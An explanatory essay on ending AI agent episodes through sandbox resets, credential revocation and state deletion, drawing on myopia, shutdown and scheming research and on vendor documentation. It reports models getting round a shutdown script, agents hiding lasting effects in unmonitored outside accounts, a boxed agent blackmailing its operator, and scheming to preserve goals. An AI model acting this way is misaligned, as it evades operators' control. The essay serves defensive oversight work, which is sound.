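# Enforcing the end of an AI agent's episode with disposable sandboxes and resets

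## Episodes, short-horizon agents and what a reset is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites, sending messages and calling other companies' services. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, often gives it one bounded job, such as fixing a bug or handling a customer's complaint. An episode is a single run of this kind, with a stated start and end. The agent stops when the episode ends, but files it created may stay on the disk, programs it started may keep running and accounts it opened may stay open. Operators can deal with much of this without relying on the agent's good behaviour, by wiping the machine it worked on, cancelling the access it obtained and deleting its notes.

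Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor for one day to repair a kitchen, and lends him the keys. The day is the episode. Horizon is how far into the future someone's objective counts outcomes, so if the contractor cares only about finishing by six and getting paid, his horizon is one day. His reach is how far into the future his actions have effects, whether or not he cares about them, and it is much longer. The pipe he fitted may leak in March. If nobody asks for the keys back, he can open the front door next year, and so can anyone he lends them to. His short horizon doesn't limit his reach, so it isn't a good reason to leave the locks unchanged.

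The same confusion arises easily with software. Researchers call a short horizon "myopia". An agent is nominally myopic when its developer says it cares only about the current episode, or trains it to do so, but nothing stops its state or effects from lasting beyond that episode.

An agent labelled short-horizon may also have goals that extend beyond its episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the "intuitive episode", the natural unit a developer chooses to call an episode (a game of chess, a chat with a user), from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. These can differ in length. Even where they match, training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could in principle produce a model that wants to maximise coins over all time, because both goals earn the same reward within the ten minutes.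 The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which the training might produce but does not guarantee. An operator's reset acts on the intuitive episode, the run with a stated start and end, and does not establish what training did to the model's goals.

### Why a short horizon looks safer

Money, computing power, access rights and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. An agent with a goal far in the future therefore has a reason to acquire these resources early and avoid shutdown. If its objective instead counts nothing that happens after five o'clock, it gains nothing from resources it could use only after five. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) bases a proof on this idea. In its setup, the agent is in a sealed room and its rewards are final before the door opens.

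Theorists usually model concern for the future with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 95 percent at γ = 0.999. For a class of simplified decision problems, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that the best policies tend to keep options open and so tend to avoid shutdown, a state the agent cannot leave. It only conjectures that when γ is close to 1 such policies accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes the conjecture for lacking an extended argument. In another simple model, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly shows that an agent with no built-in aversion to gaining power at human expense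 has an incentive to confront its overseers if and only if γ exceeds a critical value.

Unfortunately, patience is also much of what makes an agent useful. Thornley (2024) shows in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under a few conditions on how an agent ranks outcomes, even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later. The more patient the agent, the larger the loss it will accept. Suppose an agent prefers running on to shutting down at some later step, and would give up an amount e now for a large enough gain at that step. It then prefers "lose e, run on, collect the gain" to "lose nothing, shut down", so it will give up e to keep the button unpressed. By a parallel argument, an agent that prefers shutdown will accept a loss to bring it about. An agent with no patience would consider only its next action, and Thornley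 expects that people would get little use out of it.

Limiting an agent's horizon to an episode seems to preserve some of the usefulness of planning and some of the safety of a short horizon. The agent can be patient up to the boundary and indifferent beyond it, unlike an agent that discounts steeply throughout. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of short-horizon training might yield agents incapable of the long-term planning that many intended uses require. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider long-term planning agents of every kind dangerous and would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones, partly because they doubt that testing would reveal the dangerous tendencies. On that view, the safety of a short horizon justifies losing a good deal of usefulness.

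Researchers disagree about how much danger there is to avoid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theoretical case for danger needs substantial extra assumptions, because an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and a request to shut down is itself a sign that continuing might be harmful. Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and continued in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up, a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen,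 and the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence for resistance in a catastrophe, which seems right, because the experiment used one harmless task and much of the stubborn behaviour came from one model. But a model could behave this way without caring about what happens after the episode, since an objective that counts only the current list of problems already gives it a reason to keep working through it. A short horizon therefore weakens an agent's reason to resist the end of an episode but not its reason to resist interruption in the middle of one, so an operator still needs a way to stop the run that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

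### What a short-horizon agent can leave running

Suppose an operator asks an agent to keep a shop's website up during an afternoon sale. The agent could sensibly write a small script that checks the site every minute and restarts it when it fails. When the afternoon ends, the agent stops, but the script keeps running until somebody notices it. This can happen without a long horizon or ill intent. A short horizon may even make it more likely, because cleaning up takes effort, and an agent whose objective counts only what happens within the episode gets no credit for it unless the operator makes it part of the task.

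The leftover program can be another agent. The first agent may hand part of its job to a second one with an open-ended instruction, and the second agent does not inherit the first one's deadline. Some formal work on shutdown accounts for this. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives an agent that has shut down without creating any remote subagents as one example of a safe end state, but notes that their creation may be hard to quantify in practice. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a stronger condition, that a dependably short-sighted agent should, among other things, never change itself into, or create, an agent that reasons differently. According to the paper, causal decision theory, the standard theory on which an agent judges actions by their effects,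 fails this condition.

Harm can also build up across episodes without anyone planning it. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that limits how far ahead an agent optimises, acknowledges that such an agent can stumble on the first half of a long exploit because that half happens to earn reward within its short horizon. The agent then needs to look only a short way ahead to find the rest. If the first half is a file or a changed setting that survives the episode boundary, a later run can continue from it. Removing the file or undoing the setting blocks this path whatever the agent's horizon, which is a large part of the case for resets.

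### Sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and snapshots

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent runs programs and changes files. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes a Unix-like environment with its own files, command line and installed software, and controlled access to outside systems.

The isolation can come from a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs that the host computer's operating system separates from the rest and gives their own view of the files and network. These programs still share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, with everything else on the machine. OpenAI's guide uses Docker, a popular tool for making containers, for isolation on a developer's own computer. A virtual machine is an entire computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and kernel. It usually takes longer to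 start and uses more memory than a container, but a program trying to break out has to get past the software that imitates the computer, which generally has fewer places to attack than a shared kernel.

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state to which the operator can return it. The contents of snapshots vary widely. Virtual machine software can often save the memory along with the disk, so the restored machine resumes mid-task with its programs still running. In OpenAI's system, a snapshot holds the contents of the workspace, which the operator can load into a fresh sandbox. It excludes any remote storage the operator has attached, so if the agent overwrote a document there, restoring the snapshot will not recover the old version.

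The harness is the software that calls the model, passes on its commands, and keeps the approvals and the history of the run. The guide favours running it outside the sandbox, in infrastructure the operator trusts. This is sound security practice, but it means an operator can destroy the sandbox and still have a full record of the episode to feed into the next one.

### Three operations

Ending an episode from outside therefore takes three separate operations.

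One is the reset itself, in which the operator returns the environment to a known starting state, or destroys it and starts a new one. This undoes changes to files and installed software and stops programs running inside the sandbox, including the website script if the agent started it there.

Another is revocation, which means ending access rights or removing resources that the agent obtained or created outside its sandbox. If the agent rented a server from a cloud company and put the script there, wiping the sandbox does nothing to the server. A password or access key that the agent copied elsewhere also keeps working until someone cancels it.

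The operator must also discard the agent's own state, meaning the conversation history, the notes it wrote for later use and the harness's record of the agent's progress. Otherwise the next run starts in a clean sandbox but still has the previous run's plans.

In the kitchen example, these mean putting the room back as it was, collecting the keys and cancelling any orders placed in the homeowner's name, and keeping the previous contractor's notebook from the next one. Skipping any one of them leaves a gap that the others do not cover. A fresh start also does not always happen by default. OpenAI's software reuses a live sandbox if the developer supplies one. Otherwise it looks for stored state to resume from, and it creates a new sandbox only if it finds none. An operator who wants a clean boundary therefore has to make sure that the software has no live sandbox or stored state to use.

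### The episodic design

Developers have usually built language-model agents to discard everything at the end of a task, so doing this is not a special safety measure. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this design the episodic contract. The agent receives a task, reasons, calls its tools, returns a result and resets. The reset erases what the agent observed and which tool outputs it trusted. The design appeals to developers because it limits most of the reasoning about safety to a single episode. If the current prompt is clean and the operator has authorised the current tool calls, the agent is well behaved, and nobody has to check what happened in earlier episodes.

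An always-on agent, in their terms, is one whose behaviour depends on state carried over from before the current prompt or task, regardless of how long it runs. An agent that runs once a day and reads yesterday's notes is therefore always-on, while one that runs around the clock but clears everything between requests is episodic.

When state persists between episodes, checking only the current episode is not enough. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that grants access long after the user meant it to expire. Another example is a poisoned memory, where an attacker gets a false or malicious note into the agent's records during an ordinary session and the note takes effect weeks later, when the attacker has gone and every prompt looks harmless. Filtering the current prompt cannot fix this, because the harmful note is already stored. The agent may also give an answer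 that looks correct but relies on a record it should not have used, and a test that scores only answers will miss this.

Research on repairing such damage afterwards is at an early stage. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues catalogued, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that bad state affected, and none reports how well recovery worked or what resources it took. They present these counts as a description of their collection rather than the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on governance and rollback, so gaps in the search are unlikely to explain the scarcity. For now, not keeping the state is much better understood than repairing the damage it causes.

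The single-episode argument holds only for what the episode's boundary contains, and a boundary around the agent's memory is narrower than one around its effects. An agent can forget everything after changing a shared document, and the next agent to open that document will see the change. Ding and colleagues class a half-completed purchase as a persistent-state concern for a similar reason, although it isn't a memory.

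They also state the drawback bluntly: an agent that forgets everything is safe in a narrow sense but useless for long-running work. OpenAI's guide makes a similar point about commercial use, noting that useful work often outlasts one request because a person has to review a draft or the next step has to wait for a later event.

This raises two questions for anyone who wants to enforce the end of an episode. What does a reset guarantee about the agent's horizon and about what crosses the episode boundary? And how much useful work does the operator lose after letting through the results that need to survive?

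## What a reset guarantees about an agent's horizon

A reset alone guarantees nothing about an agent's horizon. When an operator wipes a machine, some of the agent's actions stop having later effects, but its objective doesn't change. Work on the sealed-room agent comes closest to proving that the end of an episode can limit what an agent has reason to want, but a sealed room works differently from a reset.

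### The boxed agent

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the design first set out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent, called BoMAI for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

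A button opens the door. If the operator presses it early, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

The agent's objective covers a single episode. If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1, then at step j the agent values a way of acting by

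V = E[ rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁ | history so far ]

which is the expected sum of the rewards from now until the last step of this episode. Rewards in later episodes do not appear in the sum. At the start of each episode the agent picks the world-model it considers most probable, a world-model being a complete hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. It then acts to make V as large as possible according to that model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that the agent can learn from them. The probability of this falls to zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

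A causal diagram of the arrangement has an arrow wherever one thing can influence another. Within an episode, the agent's actions influence the room, and the room influences the rewards. The room and the outside world can influence each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. Any path from an action to the outside world and back to a reward therefore ends at a reward in a later episode, which the agent does not count.

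Suppose the agent could talk the operator into buying it a data centre. The operator would have to leave the room to buy it, and by then the episode would be over and its last reward final. The data centre could not increase any of the episode's rewards, so the agent has no reason to ask for it.

This design doesn't wipe anything. The agent keeps its full history from one episode to the next, and the operator leaves with whatever the agent said. If the agent did ask for the data centre, the operator could buy it, and it would still be there years later. The box limits the agent's motive but not what it can affect after the episode, while a reset does the opposite.

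### Rewards set in silicon

The causal diagram describes the real world, but the agent acts on its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the door opens, the rewards are only "set in silicon", as numbers in a computer's memory that somebody could later change.

The agent might therefore wonder whether its reward is the number the operator gave or the number stored in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all its experience equally well. Under the second hypothesis, the agent could try to trick the operator, who would then leave the room and start a process that overwrites the memory with the maximum reward. An agent that believed this hypothesis would want influence over the outside world, even though by design such influence earns it nothing. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does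 not by itself show that an agent in that situation will behave well.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes the agent favour world-models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each world-model is a program with only ℓ cells of working memory for predicting events within an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. The agent's initial weight on a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, for example, each additional cell halves the weight. The 2021 version also penalises the number of internal states in the program, since doubling that number is as good as adding a cell.

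A model can save memory by waiting until the episode is over to work out what happened outside. If the current episode's rewards depend on outside events, the model has to track those events while the episode runs, which takes more memory. The penalty on memory use therefore applies to exactly the models that would give the agent a reason to interfere with the outside world.

### What the theorem proves

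Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, roughly, it does not treat an episode's rewards as depending on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Lowering β makes the memory penalty harsher. They prove in Theorem 5 that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

The proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. This forces the agent to simulate whole worlds, and Cohen and colleagues call the result "wildly intractable", meaning that no real computer could run it. The second is that nobody has tampered with the computer. The third, the Space Requirements Assumption, is the most contestable. It states that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign requires more memory during an episode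 than the true model does.

Under these assumptions, the agent's chosen model eventually becomes, with probability 1, arbitrarily accurate at predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. If the penalty is harsh enough, the chosen model also very probably ends up needing no more memory than the true one. An accurate model that was not benign would need more memory than the true one, by assumption, so the agent very probably ends up choosing a benign model.

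The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among well-performing neural-network agents in ten simple simulated environments, larger environments tended to go with larger networks. But two of the environments both had 24 state dimensions, and the smallest networks that performed well in them had widths of 400 and 1,600. A direct test would compare an environment with a strictly larger one that contains it, and they found no existing data of this kind. They present their comparison only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

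The theorem also gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but a language model starts with a lot of information about the world from its training text, as Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023). It could therefore make such plans before it has learned anything about the door.

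### The blackmail objection

An agent that cares about nothing outside the room has no reason to protect anything there. Cohen and colleagues consider that such an agent might threaten the operator with damage to the outside world unless it gets high rewards. After making the threat, the agent would have no incentive to disable it.

They reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, so it cannot carry out the threat if the operator leaves and does nothing. They add that threatening an existential catastrophe is probably not the agent's most credible option.

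The reply seems right for the sealed room, although doing nothing means losing any useful work the agent produced in that episode. It doesn't work for an agent with network access, which could start a harmful program on somebody else's server and then make its demand. The operator couldn't stop that damage by doing nothing.

### Influence first, erasure afterwards

In the box, nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the door opens, which happens only after its rewards are final. With an ordinary reset, the agent acts on the outside world throughout the episode, and the operator erases what can be erased afterwards.

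Outside influence during an episode can earn reward during that episode. Suppose a coding agent with internet access is rewarded for the share of tests its program passes by five o'clock. It could rent extra servers to try more solutions, persuade a stranger to write the hard part, or break into the machine that does the scoring. Each of these could raise its score before five. Even an agent that cares only about reward within the episode therefore has a reason to gain power before five, and wiping the sandbox at five comes too late to remove that reason.

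Putting an ordinary agent in the box would remove the reason, but it would also prevent most of the agent's work, such as installing software or answering customers. The box that Cohen and colleagues propose is a room with a glass chamber for the operator, two concrete shells, near-vacuum gaps between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If sensors detect air leaking into either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and then blows up the installation. They consider this within the budget of a nation or a large company. Operators can partly approximate the box by holding back the agent's outward actions until the score is final.

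### When the rating arrives after the boundary

The box also depends on every reward arriving before the door opens, and commercial agents often get their ratings later. Suppose a support agent's episode ends at six in the evening, when the operator resets its sandbox, and the customer fills in a satisfaction survey the next morning. If the survey is the agent's reward, the sum V includes a term that arrives some fifteen hours after the episode ends. Anything that survives the reset and influences the customer overnight can raise V.

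The agent could schedule a friendly follow-up message, or promise a discount that the company never approved. A reset would delete the scheduled message if it was waiting inside the sandbox. But the customer would still remember the promise, and may well give five stars before discovering that there is no discount. The agent doesn't need to care about next year to do any of this. Its horizon has only stretched to the time of the survey, while the operator still thinks the episode ends at six.

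If the developer also trains the model on the survey results, the mismatch affects the model itself. In the terms of *Scheming AIs*, the incentivized episode now runs until the survey, even though the intuitive episode ends at six. Carlsmith gives an upper limit for this stretching. Training that ran from 1 January to 1 July could have pressured the model to look at most six months ahead, because nothing that happened after 1 July could have affected any update. That limit is still much longer than the single afternoon the developer believes the agent considers.

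One remedy is to copy the box and count only evidence gathered before the boundary. But some of the most useful evidence takes time to appear, such as whether a bug stays fixed for a month. Raters who must decide immediately can also reward only what convinces them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. They think operators can safely work on this problem by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal.

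Another remedy is to keep the agent's environment isolated until the rating is in. This keeps late evidence usable, but it delays the work and is impossible when the rating depends on someone using the result.

Early ratings don't guarantee a short horizon either. A company might reward an agent today for decisions that its managers expect to increase profit over ten years. Carlsmith observes that if the managers judge this well enough, the agent may earn the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit. In that case, training pushes the agent towards a long horizon even though the reward is final before the episode ends.

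### Resets during training

A reset can serve three purposes. During training, it can remove the reward for strategies whose benefits come in later episodes. During use, it can remove ways for an agent whose goals already extend past the episode to affect what happens afterward. It can also clear state left behind by accident. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

The best experiments on the training job are in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). In a very simple game, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In each round, cooperating instead of defecting loses the agent half a point immediately but gains it a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to 0 so that the learning algorithm counted only the present reward. A properly short-sighted agent should therefore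 defect.

Plain learning algorithms defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but many of the agents cooperated, giving up immediate points for later ones. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

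Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, settled at around 80 to 90 percent cooperation in three of five runs. When an agent has been cooperating, its earlier cooperation has usually improved the current round, so cooperating looks better than it is.

These results show that an agent with a horizon of a single step can still behave in ways that invest in the future, as long as something carries over from one step to the next. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investments benefit another learner. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, although cooperation remained as high as 20 percent in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping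 did not work well in a simulated news service, where the articles shown to users changed what they liked and whether they came back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a reset should work better than swapping learners between environments, because it removes the carried-over benefit altogether. If the developer restores the game to the same state before every round, an agent that cooperates loses half a point and gains nothing later, regardless of which outer loop does the selecting. Krueger and colleagues did not test this version, but the result follows from the payoffs. A developer could not do the same for a real news service, because the users' interests and loyalty carry over and cannot be restored outside a simulation.

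Thorough resets in training can remove the reward for investing in later episodes, but they do much less to remove goals that extend to those episodes. In Carlsmith's example, one agent wants gold coins in the current episode and another also wants them in later episodes. If nothing carries over, both behave the same way, because neither can do anything now about later coins. They therefore earn the same reward, and training on reward doesn't favour the short-horizon agent.

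Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode. Goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may keep that goal after the five minutes are up. On the other hand, training never directly pushes a model towards such a goal, and it discourages the goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for somebody to solve the problem within the next century, it scores badly, and training discourages whatever led it to do so.

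Resets weaken the penalty that training puts on long-term goals. Such a goal lowers a model's reward only when the model sees a chance to give up something now for something later, and a thorough reset removes those chances. Carlsmith mentions a scarcity of such trade-offs as one way a goal with no time limit could get through training unchanged. A developer who resets everything between training episodes therefore removes pressure both towards and against long horizons. To select against them, the developer would have to include some episodes in which the model can produce a lasting effect only by giving up reward.

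Even that may not work on a model that understands its situation. Resetting the environment doesn't reset the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The purpose of training is to change these from one episode to the next, so each training episode can affect all later ones through them. Carlsmith worries most about a model that earns high reward in order to keep its goals intact and gain power later. Such a model would turn down the tempting trade-offs in training, so its record would look like that of a short-horizon agent.

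Developers can also try to shorten the agent's horizon directly by changing the training objective, as MONA does, but they need separate evidence that this works.

### Resets against an agent that wants to outlast them

When the agent is in use, the operator's reset usually plays no part in training, unless the developer keeps training the model on its interactions with users. The reset can make lasting effects harder to achieve, but an agent whose goals extend past the episode then has a reason to put those effects wherever the reset doesn't reach.

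Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting effect earns the agent 10 units of reward and placing it uses up 1. If the effect outlasts the episode with probability p, the agent's expected gain is 10p − 1. The agent can place the effect through five routes: a file, a background program, a saved note, a copied password and an account with another company. Without resets, an effect placed through any of the first four survives with probability 0.9. Resets, which include cancelling the password, cut this to 0.01. An effect placed through the outside account survives with probability 0.6 with or without resets, because the operator doesn't know about the account.

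| Route | Survival before | Expected gain before | Survival after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, program, note or password | 0.9 | 8 | 0.01 | −0.9 |
| Outside account | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |

The operator's resets have made four of the five routes a net loss for the agent, and average survival across the five has fallen by about 85 percent, from 0.84 to about 0.13. But the agent picks the best route available. That route used to be worth 8, and now it is the account, which is worth 5, so the agent's best expected gain has fallen by less than 40 percent.

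To leave this agent with nothing to gain, the operator has to bring every route's survival down to 0.1 or less, where the expected gain is at most 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0. The threshold is the cost divided by the value, so it falls as the effect becomes more valuable to the agent. If the effect is worth 1,000, the threshold is 0.001. A reset that works 99 times in 100 no longer deters the agent, because even the four routes at 0.01 each give an expected gain of 9.

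Making effects harder to place works as well as making them less likely to survive. In the original example, the outside account stops being worthwhile if the agent must give up 6 to open it. The agent acts on its beliefs about what will survive, which may be wrong. It might overlook the account, or waste effort on a route that the operator has closed. An operator shouldn't count on the agent overlooking a route, though, because the agent may run thousands of times and needs to find it only once.

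### Leftovers that nobody intended

Resets work much better against accidental leftovers, because these aren't concentrated where they are most likely to survive. If 100 of them are spread evenly over the same five routes, an average of 84 survive without resets and about 13 survive with them, so the 85 percent figure applies here.

This job matters even if the agent's horizon really is short. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and that the behaviour may still occur incidentally. BoMAI has no reason either to cause or to avoid lasting changes outside its room. The same is true of the agent that left its website script running.

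Small survival rates also add up. In this example, an operator who runs 1,000 episodes a day, each with one accidental leftover, accumulates about 128 surviving leftovers a day, 120 of them in outside accounts. An agent with long-term goals would also choose the outside account as its route. Closing that route would do more against either problem than further improving the other four, but the operator first has to find out that the account exists.

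## Listing what an episode leaves behind

The first practical step is to list every route out of the episode, meaning any way something done in it can affect what happens afterwards. Even an ordinary repair job can open many.

Suppose a web shop gives an agent from 2 to 4 p.m. to fix a checkout fault. Some customers get an error when they pay, and the shop has charged one of them twice. The agent copies the shop's code into its sandbox, edits it and installs packages, which leaves (1) changed files and packages. It starts (2) a background process that places a test order every minute. It rents (3) a test server through the shop's cloud account and creates (4) an access token, which works like a password, so that the server can fetch the code. It sets up (5) a nightly job that calls a language model to look for new faults. It submits its fix as (6) a proposed code change for a developer to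 review. It sends (7) a $40 refund to the customer who was charged twice and (8) emails to 12 customers whose orders failed. Finally, it saves in its memory store, for later runs to read, (9) a note that checkout faults usually come from the discount code.

Each step makes sense for an agent that cares only about fixing the fault by four, but all nine are still there afterwards unless somebody has dealt with them.

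### Turn, task or session

The list depends on where the episode ends. The operator can end it after a turn, which is one message to the agent and the work it does in response, or after a task, which is the whole job from assignment to accepted result. Most products use the session as their unit. OpenAI defines a session as a durable instance of an agent that works on tasks and responds to input, so one session can contain many turns and several tasks.

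Ending the episode after every turn gives leftovers the least time to build up, but unfinished work then has to be carried into the next episode. If the agent stops after twenty minutes to ask a question, a reset deletes the half-written fix. Suppose the checkout job takes 12 turns, and copying the code and installing the packages takes five minutes each turn. Setup then uses 60 of the 120 minutes. The operator could instead save the half-finished files and load them into the next sandbox, but that brings back much of what the reset was meant to remove.

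Vendors generally keep the environment up between turns. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, files persist from one turn to the next, and connected sandboxes receive signals that keep them alive in between. OpenAI may delete a sandbox only after these signals and all other activity have stopped for an hour. A background process such as the test orders can therefore keep running while the agent waits for a reply. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns operators who supply their own machines that a notice that the session is idle is not enough reason to shut the machine down, because it can arrive just before waiting input starts a new turn.

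A session is easier to enforce, because the product often ties the sandbox to it. According to *Sessions*, the French company Mistral gives its coding agent a new sandbox for each session and deletes it when the session ends. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* limits a session to 24 hours, or to three hours of waiting for the user. But finishing the job doesn't end the session. After the agent proposes a code change, the user can send more prompts, and the agent continues in the same sandbox. If the shop assigned the checkout fault at two and an unrelated tax problem at five, the second job could start with whatever the first had left behind.

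Other products allow much longer sessions. Google's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives a standard sandbox lifetime of seven days, but each new interaction restarts the timer, so a sandbox that receives a message every six days never expires. Several agents can also share the environment. The AI company Anthropic runs a similar service, which its *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes as "stateful by design". When a session finishes its work, it becomes idle rather than terminated, and Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that an idle session may still have a workflow running.

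Even deleting the session may not end everything attached to it. Deleting an OpenAI session doesn't stop a machine that the operator supplied. Runloop, which provides such machines, advises users to check for orphaned ones after any interrupted run. Deleting an Anthropic session removes its sandbox and history but leaves memory stores and credential vaults. In the example, this would remove the changed files and the background process but not the note.

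A task is closest to what the operator wants to limit, but software can't reliably tell when one is finished. A person has to decide, and if they wait for a code review, the episode may last for days. A reasonable compromise is to give each task its own session and end both at a time fixed in advance. In the example, the episode ends at four, whether or not the agent has fixed the fault. Any follow-up work, such as a reviewer's corrections, then needs a new session and a new copy of the code, but the shop does this setup once per follow-up rather than 12 times in an afternoon.

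Some effects, such as a sent email, are just as hard to undo whether the episode is a five-minute turn or a week-long session.

### Finding the routes

The safest way for the operator to make the list is to start with every system the agent could write to and consider what could remain there. The agent's own summary is a poor basis for the list because the agent may leave things out or not know about them. The harness's log is better, but it mostly records commands rather than their consequences. For example, installing a package can run scripts that start other programs.

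A list of what an episode leaves behind can't be complete if the agent can reach the whole internet. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that with unrestricted access, an agent can submit forms, change data and create accounts on other companies' sites, and that on some sites even a request that only fetches a page can change data. By default, nobody has to approve the agent's commands first. The guide recommends allowing access only to named hosts, meaning particular internet addresses, which at least leaves a finite number of sites to check.

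A host that the operator allows for downloads may also accept uploads. Anthropic has a setting that lets the sandbox download packages even when the operator has otherwise restricted its network access. It opens the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab and the package registry npm, all of which also accept uploads from people with accounts. An operator who turned it on to install one package should add those sites to the list of possible routes out of the sandbox.

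Deleting an Anthropic session also deletes its event log, which is the best evidence of what else needs cleaning up. The shop should save the log before deleting anything, since it may be the only record of which 12 customers received an email and which server the agent rented.

### What the operator can do about each item

Ding and colleagues sort persistent state by its function. Some of it, such as notes, unfinished tasks and triggers, is what the agent carries forward, and some, such as permissions and credentials, determines what the agent may do. They treat outside commitments, such as payments and messages, as consequences linked to the agent's state rather than part of it. This makes a good checklist because it covers items that few people would think of as something the agent remembers, such as a lapsed consent or a scheduled reminder. To end an episode, though, the operator mainly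 needs to know who can change each item.

The operator can restore or destroy anything the episode leaves inside the sandbox, and can revoke anything it leaves outside the sandbox in the operator's own accounts. If an item is in another party's system, the operator can only ask that party to change it or offset its effect with a new action. The operator can't remove what people have learned from the episode.

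The same type of state can fall into several of these classes. A task ledger is a record of open jobs, deadlines and half-finished work. If it survives, a later agent may resume a job that somebody has already cancelled, which Ding and colleagues call false continuity. The operator can restore the ledger if it is a to-do file in the sandbox, and delete it if it is an entry in the shop's own job-tracking system. If it is a support request to the payment company, the operator can only ask the company to close it. Triggers, the stored conditions that make an agent act later, vary in the same way.

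Permissions and credentials usually need to be revoked. An agent may have added itself to the shop's list of administrators, or a user may have approved an action for one purpose and never withdrawn the approval. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they coded dealt with authority, meaning what permits stored state to influence an action. Those works contain ways to grant and check permission but almost no ways to withdraw it as circumstances change. Waiting for a credential to expire isn't reliable. For example, Anthropic renews stored logins on the operator's behalf, according to its *Start a session*.

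A leftover copy of a credential matters less if the credential permits little. When an operator connects its own machine to OpenAI, the agent's code can read the key used to connect, but that key can't be used for anything else. The operator still has to revoke it if a copy may have left the machine.

Shared memory is harder to remove because other agents may already have read it. Deleting a note from the main store can leave its content in summaries, search indexes and skills that agents built from it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which an evaluator's bias spread to later agents through shared records, and no level of contamination was safe. The operator can in principle find and delete the copies if it runs every agent that read the note, but it can only ask another company to delete copies held by that company's agents.

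Caches are copies that software keeps to avoid repeating work. A cache inside the sandbox disappears with it, but a package cache shared by several sandboxes remains. If an agent puts an altered package there, the next sandbox can start clean and then install it. Operators should therefore treat a shared cache as a resource in their own accounts and either clear it or stop agents from writing to it.

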